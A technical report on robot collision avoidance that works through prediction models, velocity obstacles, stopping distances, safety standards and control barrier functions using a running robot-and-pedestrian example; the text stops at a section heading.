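# Avoiding collisions with agents whose intentions are unknown: prediction, coordination and safety guarantees in robot controllers

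## Two moving agents on a collision course

Collision avoidance in robotics means keeping a moving machine from hitting the objects and people around it. When the obstacles stand still, the problem is mostly geometric, and the machine has to find a path that misses them and drive it slowly enough to stop. Warehouse trucks, delivery robots, driverless cars and crewless ships also meet moving obstacles, and many of these (pedestrians, drivers, other robots) are trying not to be hit. The machine does not control them and usually cannot ask them what they intend to do. It has to act before their intentions are clear, because if it waits, it may not have enough room to brake.

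The *ego agent* is the robot or vehicle whose controller a designer is building. The *other agent* is the person, vehicle or robot that it meets but does not control. The two are on a *collision course* if keeping their current velocities would make them collide.

One such meeting serves as the running example. A robot drives along an aisle at 1.5 m/s towards a crossing 6 m ahead. With the crossing at the origin and the aisle along the x axis, the robot is at (−6, 0). A person at (0, −4.8) walks towards the same crossing along the y axis at 1.2 m/s. Both are modelled as discs whose radii add up to 0.6 m. If neither changes speed or direction, both centres would reach the crossing after 4 s, so the discs will touch shortly before then.

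### The control loop

A robot's controller repeats a short cycle many times a second. Liu and Tomizuka (2018), in *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots*, call it "see-think-do". In the "see" step, the controller uses raw sensor data to estimate where everything is and how it is moving. In the "think" step, it predicts how other agents will move and plans the robot's own motion. In the "do" step, it converts the plan into motor commands.

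The controller's *environment module* predicts what the other agent may do or will probably do. Liu and Tomizuka write it as a function that gives the other agents' motion from those agents' state and the robot's own state. Including the robot's state makes the prediction change with every plan the robot considers, but a designer can leave it out to get a fixed trajectory, which is much easier to plan around.

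Their system also divides the planning. A long-term planner uses a rough estimate of the person's path without accounting for its uncertainty. A short-term planner checks whether the next stretch of that plan enters a widening cone of places where the person could be, and detours if it does. The short-term planner acts as a *safety filter*, a component that replaces or changes a planned action when the action would make a later collision unavoidable.

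*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can bring the car to a point where braking can no longer prevent one. Roboticists call such points inevitable collision states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that distance alone does not reveal these states, because a robot may be in one while it is still far from a moving obstacle.

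A typical filter has a monitor that scores the danger of a state or an intended action, a fallback policy such as full braking, and a rule for when the fallback takes over (*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, 2026). According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and something to fall back on if its own optimisation fails. It also needs the environment module, because whether a collision is unavoidable depends on what the other agent may do. If the planner and filter share the same wrong model of the person, the filter will fail to catch the planner's mistakes.

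### Closest approach and time to contact

The simplest environment module assumes that the other agent keeps its current velocity. Under that assumption, the robot can use simple algebra to calculate whether and when the two will collide.

Let p be the person's position relative to the robot, and v the person's velocity relative to the robot. After t seconds the relative position is p + vt, and the squared distance between the centres is

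|p + vt|² = |p|² + 2(p·v)t + |v|²t².

This is a parabola in t. Completing the square gives

|p + vt|² = |v|²(t − T)² + D²,

where T = −(p·v)/|v|² and D² = |p|² − (p·v)²/|v|². T is the time to closest approach and D the distance at closest approach. (If v is zero the distance never changes and the formulas are not needed.) With R for the sum of the radii, contact begins when the distance first falls to R. That happens at T − √(R² − D²)/|v|, provided D is no greater than R.

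In the running example, p = (6, −4.8) and v = (−1.5, 1.2). The centres are 7.68 m apart and close at 1.92 m/s. The formulas give T = 4 s and D = 0, so the centres would coincide after 4 s. The agents would first touch after 4 − 0.6/1.92, or about 3.7 s.

Navigators at sea and in the air use both D and T to judge the risk of collision. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) show in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* that D alone is not enough, because a small D with a negative T means that the agents have passed their closest approach and are separating. They prove that two discs that do not yet overlap will collide exactly when T is positive and D is at most R. In a simulated encounter on parallel courses, with uncertain positions and velocities, the test on D alone flagged 42.8% of the sampled states and the joint test flagged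 21.2%, so in about half of the states flagged by D alone, the closest approach had already passed.

### The velocity obstacle

The closest-approach calculation evaluates one velocity at a time, but it is more useful for a planner to have the whole set of velocities to avoid. This set, called the *velocity obstacle*, contains every velocity of the ego agent that leads to a collision at some future time if the other agent keeps its current velocity. Fiorini and Shiller set out the method for robots in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (1998), though ships' navigators had used an equivalent construction on paper since at least 1903.

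For two discs the derivation takes four steps.

1. Two discs touch when their centres are R apart. So shrink the robot to a point and enlarge the person to a disc of radius R; the collisions are the same.
2. Describe the motion from the person's point of view. The enlarged disc now stands still at p, and the robot moves with velocity u, its own velocity minus the person's.
3. The robot's path is a ray from its position in the direction of u. The ray passes the disc's centre at a distance |p| sin θ, where θ is the angle between u and p. It therefore hits the disc when θ is at most arcsin(R/|p|). The colliding values of u fill a cone around the direction of p.
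4. Add the person's velocity back, which shifts the cone without turning it. The velocity obstacle is the cone with its tip at the person's velocity.

For the robot in the aisle, the cone's tip is at (0, 1.2) and its half-angle is arcsin(0.6/7.68), about 4.5 degrees. The robot's velocity, (1.5, 0), lies on the cone's axis. If the robot stays on its line, speeds from 1.28 to 1.77 m/s lead to a collision. At lower speeds the person passes in front of the robot, and at higher speeds the robot crosses first. If the robot can also steer, the smallest sufficient change in velocity is the distance from its present velocity to the edge of the cone. Because that velocity is on the axis, the distance equals R divided by the time left until closest approach. The required change grows faster the longer the robot waits, from 0.15 m/s now to 0.30 m/s after 2 s and 0.55 m/s after 2.9 s.

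All of this assumes that the person keeps a constant velocity and that the robot can change velocity instantly, which no real robot can. Fiorini and Shiller account for changes in the person's velocity by recomputing the velocity obstacle at regular intervals. To account for the robot's acceleration limits, they consider only the velocities it can reach within the next time step, then remove those inside the obstacle. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a target velocity is safe, the transition towards it may not be. In its example, a robot hits a pedestrian while still turning towards a collision-free velocity.

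The basic definition also has no time limit, so it forbids velocities that would cause a collision minutes from now. Designers commonly ignore collisions beyond a set time horizon. With a 3 s horizon, the robot in the aisle would not react to the person for the first 0.7 s, which avoids needless swerving but leaves less time in which a small correction is enough.

Measurement error can hide a substantial risk of collision. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a crossing in which the velocity obstacle, computed from the nominal measurements, contained none of the ego agent's possible velocities, implying zero risk. But when they drew 10,000 positions and velocities from within the error bounds, 19.2% led to a collision, which estimates the risk if all errors within the bounds are equally likely. When they enlarged the obstacle to cover every state within the bounds, it contained 53.1% of the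 ego agent's possible velocities. That share includes every velocity for which at least one error within the bounds would lead to a collision.

### How late the robot can brake

Stopping is the usual fallback, so the stopping distance determines how long the robot can wait before braking. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, its brakes take effect 0.2 s after the scene changes, and it then slows at 1.5 m/s². It covers 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 m during the delay. Braking from speed s at rate b takes another s²/(2b), here 0.75 m, for a total of 1.05 m.

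The robot has 5.4 m in which to stop with its centre 0.6 m short of the person's line. Stopping takes 1.05 m of that, so it can travel 4.35 m at full speed, which takes 2.9 s. If it decides to brake any later, it will not stop in time to stay clear of the line. A filter whose only fallback is braking would let the planner continue at 1.5 m/s until then and override it afterwards.

The deadline has almost no slack. A robot that brakes at 2.9 s comes to rest at 4.1 s, just after the person has crossed its path, and the two discs miss each other by about half a centimetre. It also supposes that the robot was cruising. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to verify a stopping rule that allows for a robot accelerating at full power throughout the delay. With A for that acceleration and ε for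 the delay, their required distance is

s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs).

Raising A from zero to 1.5 m/s² increases the distance from the earlier 1.05 m to 1.41 m and moves the deadline forward to about 2.7 s.

### The person is choosing too

The person can see the robot and react to it. So far this report has ignored that, treating the person's future path as something better sensors could predict more exactly. *Minimal predicted distance*, a study of pairs of people on crossing paths, found that walkers accurately predict how close they will pass, which is in effect the quantity D, and react accordingly. In the running example D is zero, so the person is very unlikely to keep walking steadily into the robot.

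Two experiments show how much walkers' reactions to a robot depend on its behaviour. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2017) had seven people walk across a gymnasium while a wheeled robot crossed their path at right angles, moving at a constant 1.4 m/s and never adapting to them. In 29% of 243 trials, the walker was set to pass first but gave way. No walker who was set to pass second went first, and there were no collisions. In the follow-up, *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018) programmed the robot to adapt as people do for one another. It shifted its path 2 m before the crossing point to go behind a walker who was ahead, or in front of one who was behind. With ten new participants, walkers gave up the lead in only 8% of 279 trials.

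Those percentages include trials in which the walker was behind from the start and had no lead to give up. In trials where the walker began ahead, people yielded 40% of the time to the robot that held its course and 13% of the time to the robot that adapted. The samples are small, and part of the difference may come from what people believed about the robot, because the group that met the adaptive robot had heard beforehand that it could adapt, while the other group had heard only of a moving obstacle. Either way, people in similar positions, moving at similar speeds, walked differently depending on what the robot did or what they thought it would do, so an environment module that takes only the person's position and velocity as input will be wrong about one group or the other.

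For each agent, whether slowing down prevents a collision depends on what the other does. Suppose the robot in the aisle slows from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s to let the person go first. If the person keeps the same speed, their centres pass 0.85 m apart and they avoid a collision. If instead the person slows from 1.2 to 0.96 m/s to let the robot go first, and the robot keeps its speed, they pass 0.81 m apart and also avoid a collision. But if both slow down at once, the robot reaches the crossing after 6/1.2 = 5 s and the person after 4.8/0.96 = 5 s, so their centres are still on course to meet, one second later than before.

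Two agents on a collision course can each measure and calculate correctly, choose a velocity outside the velocity obstacle, and still be wrong to assume that the other will carry on as before. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008), criticize methods that treat other agents as passively moving obstacles, and instead assume that both agents share in avoiding the collision. Gao and colleagues describe prediction and control as coupled once the other agent responds. The robot cannot first find out what a person will do and then plan, because what the person does depends partly on the plan. The two need to choose compatible actions, usually without speaking.

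### Three kinds of safety claim

If the other agent partly chooses how it moves, the claim "this robot will not collide" is incomplete. Engineers complete it in three ways, which are easy to confuse but justify very different degrees of trust.

One approach is to set limits on what the other agent can do and prove that no behaviour within them leads to a collision. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, let obstacles move in any way below a known top speed. In the running example, the robot is cruising and their rule must allow for the person turning and walking straight at it at 1.2 m/s. The robot needs 1.2 s to stop, including the delay, and in that time it travels 1.05 m and the person can cover 1.44 m. It must therefore brake while the gap is still 2.49 m, after about 2.4 s instead of 2.9 s. If the person might break into a run at 3 m/s, the robot must brake after 1.3 s in nearly every such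 encounter, even though people in an aisle seldom run.

Even then, the result is only passive safety, which means the robot will be standing still if contact occurs, though someone can still walk into it. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) observes that passive safety depends on how the obstacles behave, and that in some situations nothing stronger can be proved.

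Bajcsy and Fisac would like AI systems to stay safe under "any conceivable human behavior". Many machines cannot literally do this. Liu and Tomizuka concede that a person can always find a way to collide with a robot arm bolted to the floor, especially on purpose. A safety guarantee therefore depends heavily on which behaviour counts as permitted. Bajcsy and Fisac stress the *operational design domain*, the written statement of the conditions and behaviour under which a system is supposed to be safe. They also acknowledge that defining it pessimistically makes a machine overcautious in ordinary encounters. A proof does not help with this choice, because it covers every case in the model but does not establish whether real people stay within it.

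A designer can make a robot safe with a stated probability by accepting that some behaviour will defeat it and bounding how often that happens. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this approach. For each action it considers, the robot predicts a low estimate of the smallest safety margin that will occur. The estimate is set so that the true margin falls below it in at most a chosen fraction of validation trials, such as one in twenty. The robot takes an action only if the estimate is above zero, and otherwise uses its fallback. This lets it drive much less timidly than a proof against every sprinting pedestrian would. But the chosen fraction is a frequency over a set of trials, so it applies at a new site only if the people there behave like the people in the trials, and it can't be used to predict which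 encounter will go wrong.

With two moving agents, a safety guarantee may depend on the other agent doing its part, which the robot's designer can't control. Mitsch and colleagues note that there will be no collisions if every moving agent follows passive safety. Van den Berg and colleagues likewise prove that the motions are safe provided that the other agents reason in a similar way. Sharing the avoidance lets robots move briskly through dense groups, since no single robot has to do all of it. In the running example, the robot and the person together need to change their relative velocity by 0.15 m/s. If each contributes half, they just clear each other. If the robot contributes its half and the person, looking at a phone, contributes nothing, their centres come within 0.3 m of each other, and they collide because the radii of the two discs sum to 0.6 m.

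## Deciding what the other agent may do

Each of these claims depends on the environment module, so the module's designer must decide which movements of the other agent the robot has to allow for. The most cautious assumption is that the other agent may do anything its top speed and acceleration permit. A designer can narrow this by setting separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, or by assuming that people obey traffic rules or brake when a collision threatens. The narrowest assumption is constant velocity, which leaves the other agent exactly one future path. Narrower assumptions let the robot drive faster and pass closer, but they rule out more of what a real person might do.

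### Any motion up to a top speed

Suppose the robot knows only where the person is and that the person moves no faster than V. In t seconds the person covers a path no longer than Vt, and the straight line between the two ends of a path is never longer than the path. The person must therefore be inside a disc of radius Vt around the starting point. Every point of that disc is also within reach, by walking straight to it at V or slower, so the disc contains nothing superfluous. It grows until a new measurement starts a fresh one. This is the simplest *bounded-motion set*, and a robot that prepares for every point in it is making a *worst-case assumption*. (For more complicated motion, engineers compute such sets by reachability analysis, which a later section explains.)

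In the running example, let the person move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction, and require the robot to be at rest before any contact. A robot moving at speed s needs 0.2 + s/1.5 seconds to stop and travels 0.2s + s²/3 metres in that time. The person may spend all of it walking straight at the robot. Adding the 0.6 m at which the discs touch, the centres must be at least

S = 0.6 + 0.2s + s²/3 + 1.6(0.2 + s/1.5)

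apart when the robot decides to stop. At 1.5 m/s the terms are 0.60, 0.30, 0.75 and 1.92, which makes 3.57 m. The person's possible approach accounts for more than half of it. Mitsch and colleagues verified a rule of the same form, and it reduces to this one if the robot does not accelerate during the delay.

Solving for s gives the highest speed the robot may have at a given separation:

s = −1.9 + √(3.61 + 3(S − 0.92)).

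That is about 1.24 m/s at 3 m and 0.72 m/s at 2 m. It reaches zero at 0.92 m, because the person can still cover 0.32 m during the 0.2 s delay.

The limit slows the robot even when the person does nothing unusual. If the person walks straight across at a steady 1.2 m/s while the robot drives as fast as the formula allows, the robot starts to slow after 2.1 s, is down to about 0.26 m/s when the person passes in front of it, and reaches the crossing after about 6.3 s. With a correct prediction that the person would keep walking, it could have slowed to just under 1.28 m/s at the start and arrived after 4.7 s. In a crowd where somebody is always within 0.92 m, the robot could not move at all. This is one form of the freezing robot problem, discussed later. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots which rely on avoidance alone may halt or withdraw so often that people cannot work with them.

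### Where the figure of 1.6 m/s comes from

The speed is the walking pace in ISO 13855, an industrial standard that engineers use to decide how far from a hazard to put light curtains and similar safeguards. The current edition is the third, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the standard's speeds as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm. The arm speed applies when the calculated separation is half a metre or less. Using the arm speed here would bring the robot's permitted speed to zero at 1.0 m between centres instead of 0.92 m.

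The 2024 edition also added a calculation for machines that move. When nobody knows from which direction a person will come, the separation is

S = KT + D + M + Z,

where K is the approach speed, T the time until the machine has stopped, and M the distance the machine itself travels meanwhile. D covers how far a body part can get before the sensor reacts, and Z covers measurement error and other allowances. For the robot in the aisle, KT is 1.92 m and M is 1.05 m. Their sum, 2.97 m between the two surfaces, is the 3.57 m found above less the radii, so the standard's other two terms would come on top. *Speed and separation monitoring*, in which a robot arm slows as people approach, uses a formula of the same build. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* takes it from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose content now belongs to the robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025,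 according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and it covers only people aged 14 and over. A designer can cite the standard to justify using 1.6 m/s in a factory aisle, but not in a supermarket, where a six-year-old may run out from behind a shelf.

### Adding a limit on acceleration

The disc of radius Vt allows for a person walking north at full speed to be walking south at full speed an instant later. A limit on acceleration rules out such sudden reversals. If the person starts with velocity v and never accelerates by more than a in any direction, their position after t seconds is within at²/2 of the point they would have reached at constant velocity. The set of possible positions is again a disc, but it is centred on that point and is very small at first.

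*Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues) uses this disc with a default acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² and a top speed of 2 m/s, roughly where people change from walking to running. In the 1.2 s that the robot in the aisle needs to stop, this acceleration limit keeps the person within 0.43 m of the predicted point, while the speed-only disc grows to a radius of 1.92 m.

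Koschi and colleagues checked the sets against recordings of 11 walking pedestrians, made from a moving vehicle. Looking two seconds ahead, the sets contained every recorded position. This supports the method more than the 0.6 m/s² limit, because the sets also allowed for errors of 0.21 to 1.5 m/s in measured speed, and an error of 1.5 m/s alone widens a two-second prediction by 3 m. At 0.6 m/s², a person walking at 1.2 m/s would need two seconds to stop, but people who notice a robot can stop much faster. To account for this, they raise either limit as soon as a measurement exceeds it, but that correction comes only after the person has begun to move unexpectedly.

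### Different limits for different classes

A bicycle cannot step sideways and a pedestrian cannot move at 40 km/h, so one pair of limits for everybody makes the sets larger than necessary. Separate limits for each class avoid this without assuming anything about what people want, but they depend on the robot recognizing the class.

On 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still roughly 100 m away. The system classified her first as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit her at 39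 mph.

A module can guard against classification errors by applying the loosest limits among all the classes that still fit the measurements. The robot then slows down for some parked bicycles, but the safety guarantee no longer depends on the first classification being right.

### Counting on the rules

The Tempe system's design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigators' report as quoted in Fortune (2019). The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

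Designers have good reason to assume that people follow rules. Without that assumption, a controller would have to treat every pedestrian as someone who might step into the road at any moment, and the car could never pass one at an ordinary speed. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023), which describes a car that replans repeatedly over a short horizon, explicitly assumes that pedestrians are rational and obey the road code. In its equations, a simulated pedestrian who strays sideways steers back to the path on the map. The paper calls this "somewhat strict" and concedes that real walking varies with personal preference, the surroundings and other pedestrians.

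Koschi and colleagues treat rules as assumptions that the controller can drop one at a time. By default a pedestrian stays on pavements and on crossings where pedestrians have priority. Once a person breaks a rule, or can no longer avoid breaking it, the module enlarges the predicted area accordingly:

- If the person is on a crossing without having priority, the area takes in all crossings.
- If the person cannot stop before the kerb, it adds the stretch of road needed to stop at 0.6 m/s².
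- If the person cannot stop within that stretch either, it adds a strip 2 m wide straight across the road.
- If the person is already walking along the roadway, it adds a 1 m margin beside the pavement.

The method extends the group's software tool, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, which also removes an assumption for an individual road user when it detects that the road user has violated it. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extended the approach to people and vehicles that may be hidden from the car behind an obstruction.

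The module may drop a rule too late for the car to react. A person walking towards the kerb at 1.2 m/s and slowing at 0.6 m/s² needs 1.2 m to stop, so the module predicts a stop until the person is closer than that. It therefore changes its prediction only about one second before the person steps into the road. In that second, a car at 50 km/h covers 14 m, which is about its whole braking distance at 7 m/s². Whether the car can still react depends on how far away it is. SPOT's guarantee is accordingly limited to the car not *causing* a collision, and collisions can still occur.

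### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

If physical limits are too loose and rules too strict, a careful designer needs an intermediate criterion for which behaviour to expect. For road vehicles, the engineering association IEEE has tried to provide one in the standard IEEE 2846-2022. An overview by IEEE (2022) introduces the idea with a human driver passing a pedestrian on the pavement. The pedestrian could jump into the road without warning, but the driver does not plan for this because experience suggests that pedestrians rarely do it. Under the standard, behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

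The standard covers common driving situations, such as following another road user, driving beside one, or meeting one at an intersection with a blocked view. For each, it lists the quantities that the designer has to bound. When a pedestrian crosses the road, these include the pedestrian's speed, rate of change of direction, and response time. The crossing and intersection scenarios explicitly allow for people who cross against the signal or ignore the right of way, so a module that assumes everyone obeys these rules would not satisfy them.

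The lists use symbols for quantities such as maximum speed and leave the designer to choose the values. Regulations set hardly any of these values when the overview appeared. The overview cites two: a German rule that lets an automated car assume the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on lane keeping that treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

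IEEE lists the standard as active (IEEE, 2022), with an amendment, 2846a-2025, that adds scenarios and types of road user (IEEE, 2024). The standard does not supply values, but a separate recommended practice, number 3321 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to choose them for a given situation, update them as it unfolds, and validate the choice. IEEE's working group says that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A vehicle can therefore misclassify a pedestrian, as in Tempe, even if its designer has bounded every quantity on the list.

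### Reading the limits off recorded traffic

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, measured the bounds from almost three hours of drone recordings made at a university campus in Aachen. The recordings include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their program treats each car in turn as the ego vehicle, looks for situations that match one of four scenarios adapted from the standard, and stores the speeds, accelerations and headings of everyone involved. It sets each upper limit to the largest value recorded for that scenario and class.

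Among 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, the top speed was 8.24 m/s and the top acceleration was 6.45 m/s², more than ten times the default of Koschi and colleagues. Speeds in the literature review behind the IEEE standard vary just as widely, from 1.8 m/s for the fastest walkers in one laboratory study to 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, about the peak speed of a world-record sprint. The choice among such values matters a great deal to the robot in the aisle, which begins the encounter 7.68 m from the person.

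| Assumed top speed | Source of the figure | Separation needed at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | ISO, walking | 3.57 m |
| 2.0 m/s | Koschi and colleagues, default | 4.05 m |
| 4.0 m/s | IEEE, fastest jogger in a laboratory study | 6.45 m |
| 8.24 m/s | Certad and colleagues, fastest recorded crossing | 11.54 m |
| 12.4 m/s | IEEE, running jaywalker | 16.53 m |

With either of the last two figures, the robot would be driving too fast before the encounter had even begun.

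An observed maximum is also a poor guide to future cases. If the cases are interchangeable draws from the same source, the chance that the next one exceeds the largest of n is 1/(n + 1). For the 1,464 crossings that is about 0.07%, so a fleet that meets 10,000 such pedestrians a day should expect about seven a day to break at least the limit on pedestrian speed. Certad and colleagues found only three cases of cars driving behind a pedestrian, so the chance that the next case exceeds their maximum is one in four, and they warn that this bound may not be representative. The true rates may be higher, because the same person can appear in several cases and pedestrians in a city centre at night may behave differently from those on a campus on weekdays.

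Such recordings are most likely to miss rare, violent actions. In 328 cases, the hardest braking by a vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s², a fifth of the braking designers should expect under the German rule. No one made an emergency stop during those three hours. A car designed with the recorded figure as the limit would follow too closely to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop.

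*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) sorts recorded tracks of pedestrians at an intersection in Tianjin by what they were doing and learns a separate reachable set for each mode. It scores the sets by how often they contain the pedestrian's true future position. This gives a frequency instead of just a maximum, though the test portion of the data lasted only about 100 seconds.

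Recordings are even less informative about what people would do in an emergency. IEEE 2846 includes lower bounds as well as upper ones, such as the minimum braking to expect from a vehicle behind. In Certad and colleagues' data, that minimum was 0.0001 m/s², effectively zero. Most drivers in the sample had no reason to brake, so very little can be inferred from their behaviour about how hard they would brake if they had to.

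### Counting on an evasive action

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) makes that missing fact an explicit assumption. The designer names a few *backup actions*, such as braking while steering a little to either side, and assumes that a person will consider at least one of them when a collision threatens. The person may otherwise act freely, so the designer need not list everything a person may do. This requires less of the designer than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule-based scheme treated later, which according to the paper requires the designer to specify all the actions that the robot may take.

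The proposal makes three assumptions about the person:

1. Avoiding a collision comes before every other goal. If the person has a plan that is safe against everything they expect the robot to do, they follow a safe plan.
2. Among the things they expect is the robot's own backup action, for instance slowing gradually to a stop without changing direction.
3. If they have no plan that is certain to be safe, they take one of the named backup actions.

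The robot can then use any planner, even one that ignores people, with a safety filter. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the planner's action would lead to. It then computes a region containing every state that could follow if the robot performed its backup action and the person performed any sequence of their own backup actions. If the whole region is free of collisions, and both agents are certain to come to rest within a fixed number of steps, the robot takes the planner's action. Otherwise, it performs its backup action.

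The proof is by induction over time steps. The robot starts at rest in a safe state. The filter accepts an action only if the robot can still brake safely afterwards. If it rejects the action, the robot brakes, which the previous check confirmed was safe. If a person has a safe plan, they avoid the collision by the first assumption. If they don't, the check has already covered the action they take. Inala and colleagues call the result *safe modulo fault*. They use "fault" to mean only that someone behaved outside the model, and they make the designer responsible for choosing a model that reasonable people satisfy.

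The filter's tests in simulated driving included a merge, a crossing and a left turn across oncoming traffic. The robot's backup action was to brake at a rate of 1 in the simulation's units, and the person's was to brake at 0.5 to 1 while steering by at most 18 degrees. The tests compared three controllers: a planner that drove straight for its goal and ignored people, the same planner with the filter, and a more careful planner that assumed people would keep a constant velocity and penalized collisions.

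In 100 runs with simulated people, the filtered planner never collided and was on average only slightly slower than the reckless one. The constant-velocity planner was slower and still had some unsafe runs. But Inala and colleagues had tuned the backup actions to be as aggressive as possible while remaining safe with those same simulated people, so the lack of collisions partly reflects the tuning.

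The trials with 18 human participants, who steered with a keyboard, are the better test, and in them the filter did not always prevent a collision. The constant-velocity planner was somewhat safer, although the filtered planner reached its goal much sooner. Participants were told to put safety first but to try to beat the robot to the goal, which may have made them bolder than ordinary drivers. Inala and colleagues respond that a designer could choose more cautious settings and fit them to data from real drivers. That is true, but such data contain few examples of emergency braking. The collisions do not contradict the theorem, because either some participants did not brake as the model required or they braked too late.

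A designer who assumes that the other agent will brake can also use that assumption to make the robot keep a larger distance. Mitsch and colleagues define *passive friendly safety*, under which the robot stops early enough that the other agent also has room to stop before hitting it. For an agent with top speed V, reaction time τ and braking rate b, this adds τV + V²/(2b) to the separation. If the person in the aisle needs 0.5 s to react and then slows at 1.5 m/s², the separation grows by 1.65 m, from 3.57 to 5.22 m. Inala and colleagues instead use the person's ability to brake to let the robot move faster.

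### One predicted path

Constant velocity is the narrowest assumption in common use. It requires no data about people beyond the current measurement, it makes the velocity obstacle a simple cone, and it is usually accurate over a few tenths of a second. If the person accelerates steadily, the error grows with the square of time. At 0.6 m/s², the prediction is off by 3 cm after 0.3 s, 0.3 m after 1 s and 1.2 m after 2 s, which is twice the distance at which the two discs touch.

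Assuming constant velocity also ignores how the person might react to the robot. Yet with real people, the planner that made this assumption had fewer unsafe runs than the filter with a safety proof. Safety in practice depends on the whole controller, and a planner that replans often and heavily penalizes predicted collisions can make up for some of its prediction errors.

The planner and the filter can make different assumptions about what a person will do. In Liu and Tomizuka's robot, for example, the planner uses a single predicted path, while the filter allows for a wider set of movements. A wrong prediction in the planner then doesn't cause a collision as long as the person stays within the filter's set. The designer therefore has to be able to justify the filter's set, but can choose whichever prediction is most often right for the planner.

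## Sharing the avoidance between agents

A controller that relies on another agent to help avoid a collision needs information about how much that agent will help. Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in an aisle, each driving at 1.5 m/s, with 6 m of free space between them. If both brake at 0.375 m/s², each stops after 4 s and 3 m, so they come to rest just touching. If only one brakes, the gap after t seconds is 6 − 3t + 0.1875t² metres, and the robots collide after about 2.3 s, only a third of a second later than if neither had braked.

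One robot could avoid the collision alone, but it would have to brake at 0.75 m/s², stop after 2 s, and then accelerate backwards to 1.5 m/s. Under *reciprocity*, the assumption that the other agent will do a known share of the avoiding, the robot brakes half as hard and doesn't need to reverse. To divide the work, the designer first needs a condition that the two robots must satisfy together.

### A condition on the pair

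A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function h of the state that is positive when the state is safe. The controller limits how fast h can decrease. In the simplest version, it allows only actions for which ḣ ≥ −kh, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and k is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly while it is large but forces it to level off as it nears zero. At worst, h decays like e^(−kt), which never reaches zero. A function h is a CBF only if every safe state has at least one action that satisfies this condition on ḣ.

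Santillo and Jankovic (2020), in *Collision Free Navigation with Interacting, Non-Communicating Obstacles*, apply this to discs that can accelerate in any direction. Let ξ be the position of robot 1 relative to robot 2, v its relative velocity, u₁ and u₂ the two accelerations, and r the smallest permitted distance between the centres. Their function is

h = |ξ|² − r².

Differentiating it twice gives

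ḣ = 2ξ·v,

ḧ = 2|v|² + 2ξ·(u₁ − u₂).

The accelerations appear only in ḧ, so a limit on ḣ alone would not tell the controller what to do. Santillo and Jankovic therefore require

ḧ + l₁ḣ + l₀h ≥ 0,

with l₁ = 5 and l₀ = 6 in their simulations. To see why this works, let g = ḣ + 2h. With those constants the condition becomes ġ + 3g ≥ 0, so if g starts at zero or above, it stays there. That means ḣ ≥ −2h at all times, which is the simple condition again, and h cannot become negative. The argument fails if the robots start out too close for their closing speed, because g is then negative from the start.

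Substituting the derivatives turns the condition into a limit on the accelerations:

a + 2ξ·(u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0, where a = 2|v|² + 2l₁ξ·v + l₀(|ξ|² − r²).

If a is positive, the robots may accelerate towards each other a little. If a is negative, they have to accelerate apart, which for approaching robots usually means braking.

For the robots in the aisle, let r be 0.6 m, the sum of their radii. Their centres start 6.6 m apart, and a is 79.2, so either robot may keep its speed. At a steady closing speed of 3 m/s, a reaches zero after 0.73 s, when the centres are 4.4 m apart. From then on the robots must brake at up to 0.82 m/s² each, more than twice the steady rate that they would have needed if they had braked from the start. Smaller values of l₁ and l₀ can make the braking start earlier and be gentler, but then robots also slow down in encounters that would have ended safely anyway.

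### Who supplies the acceleration

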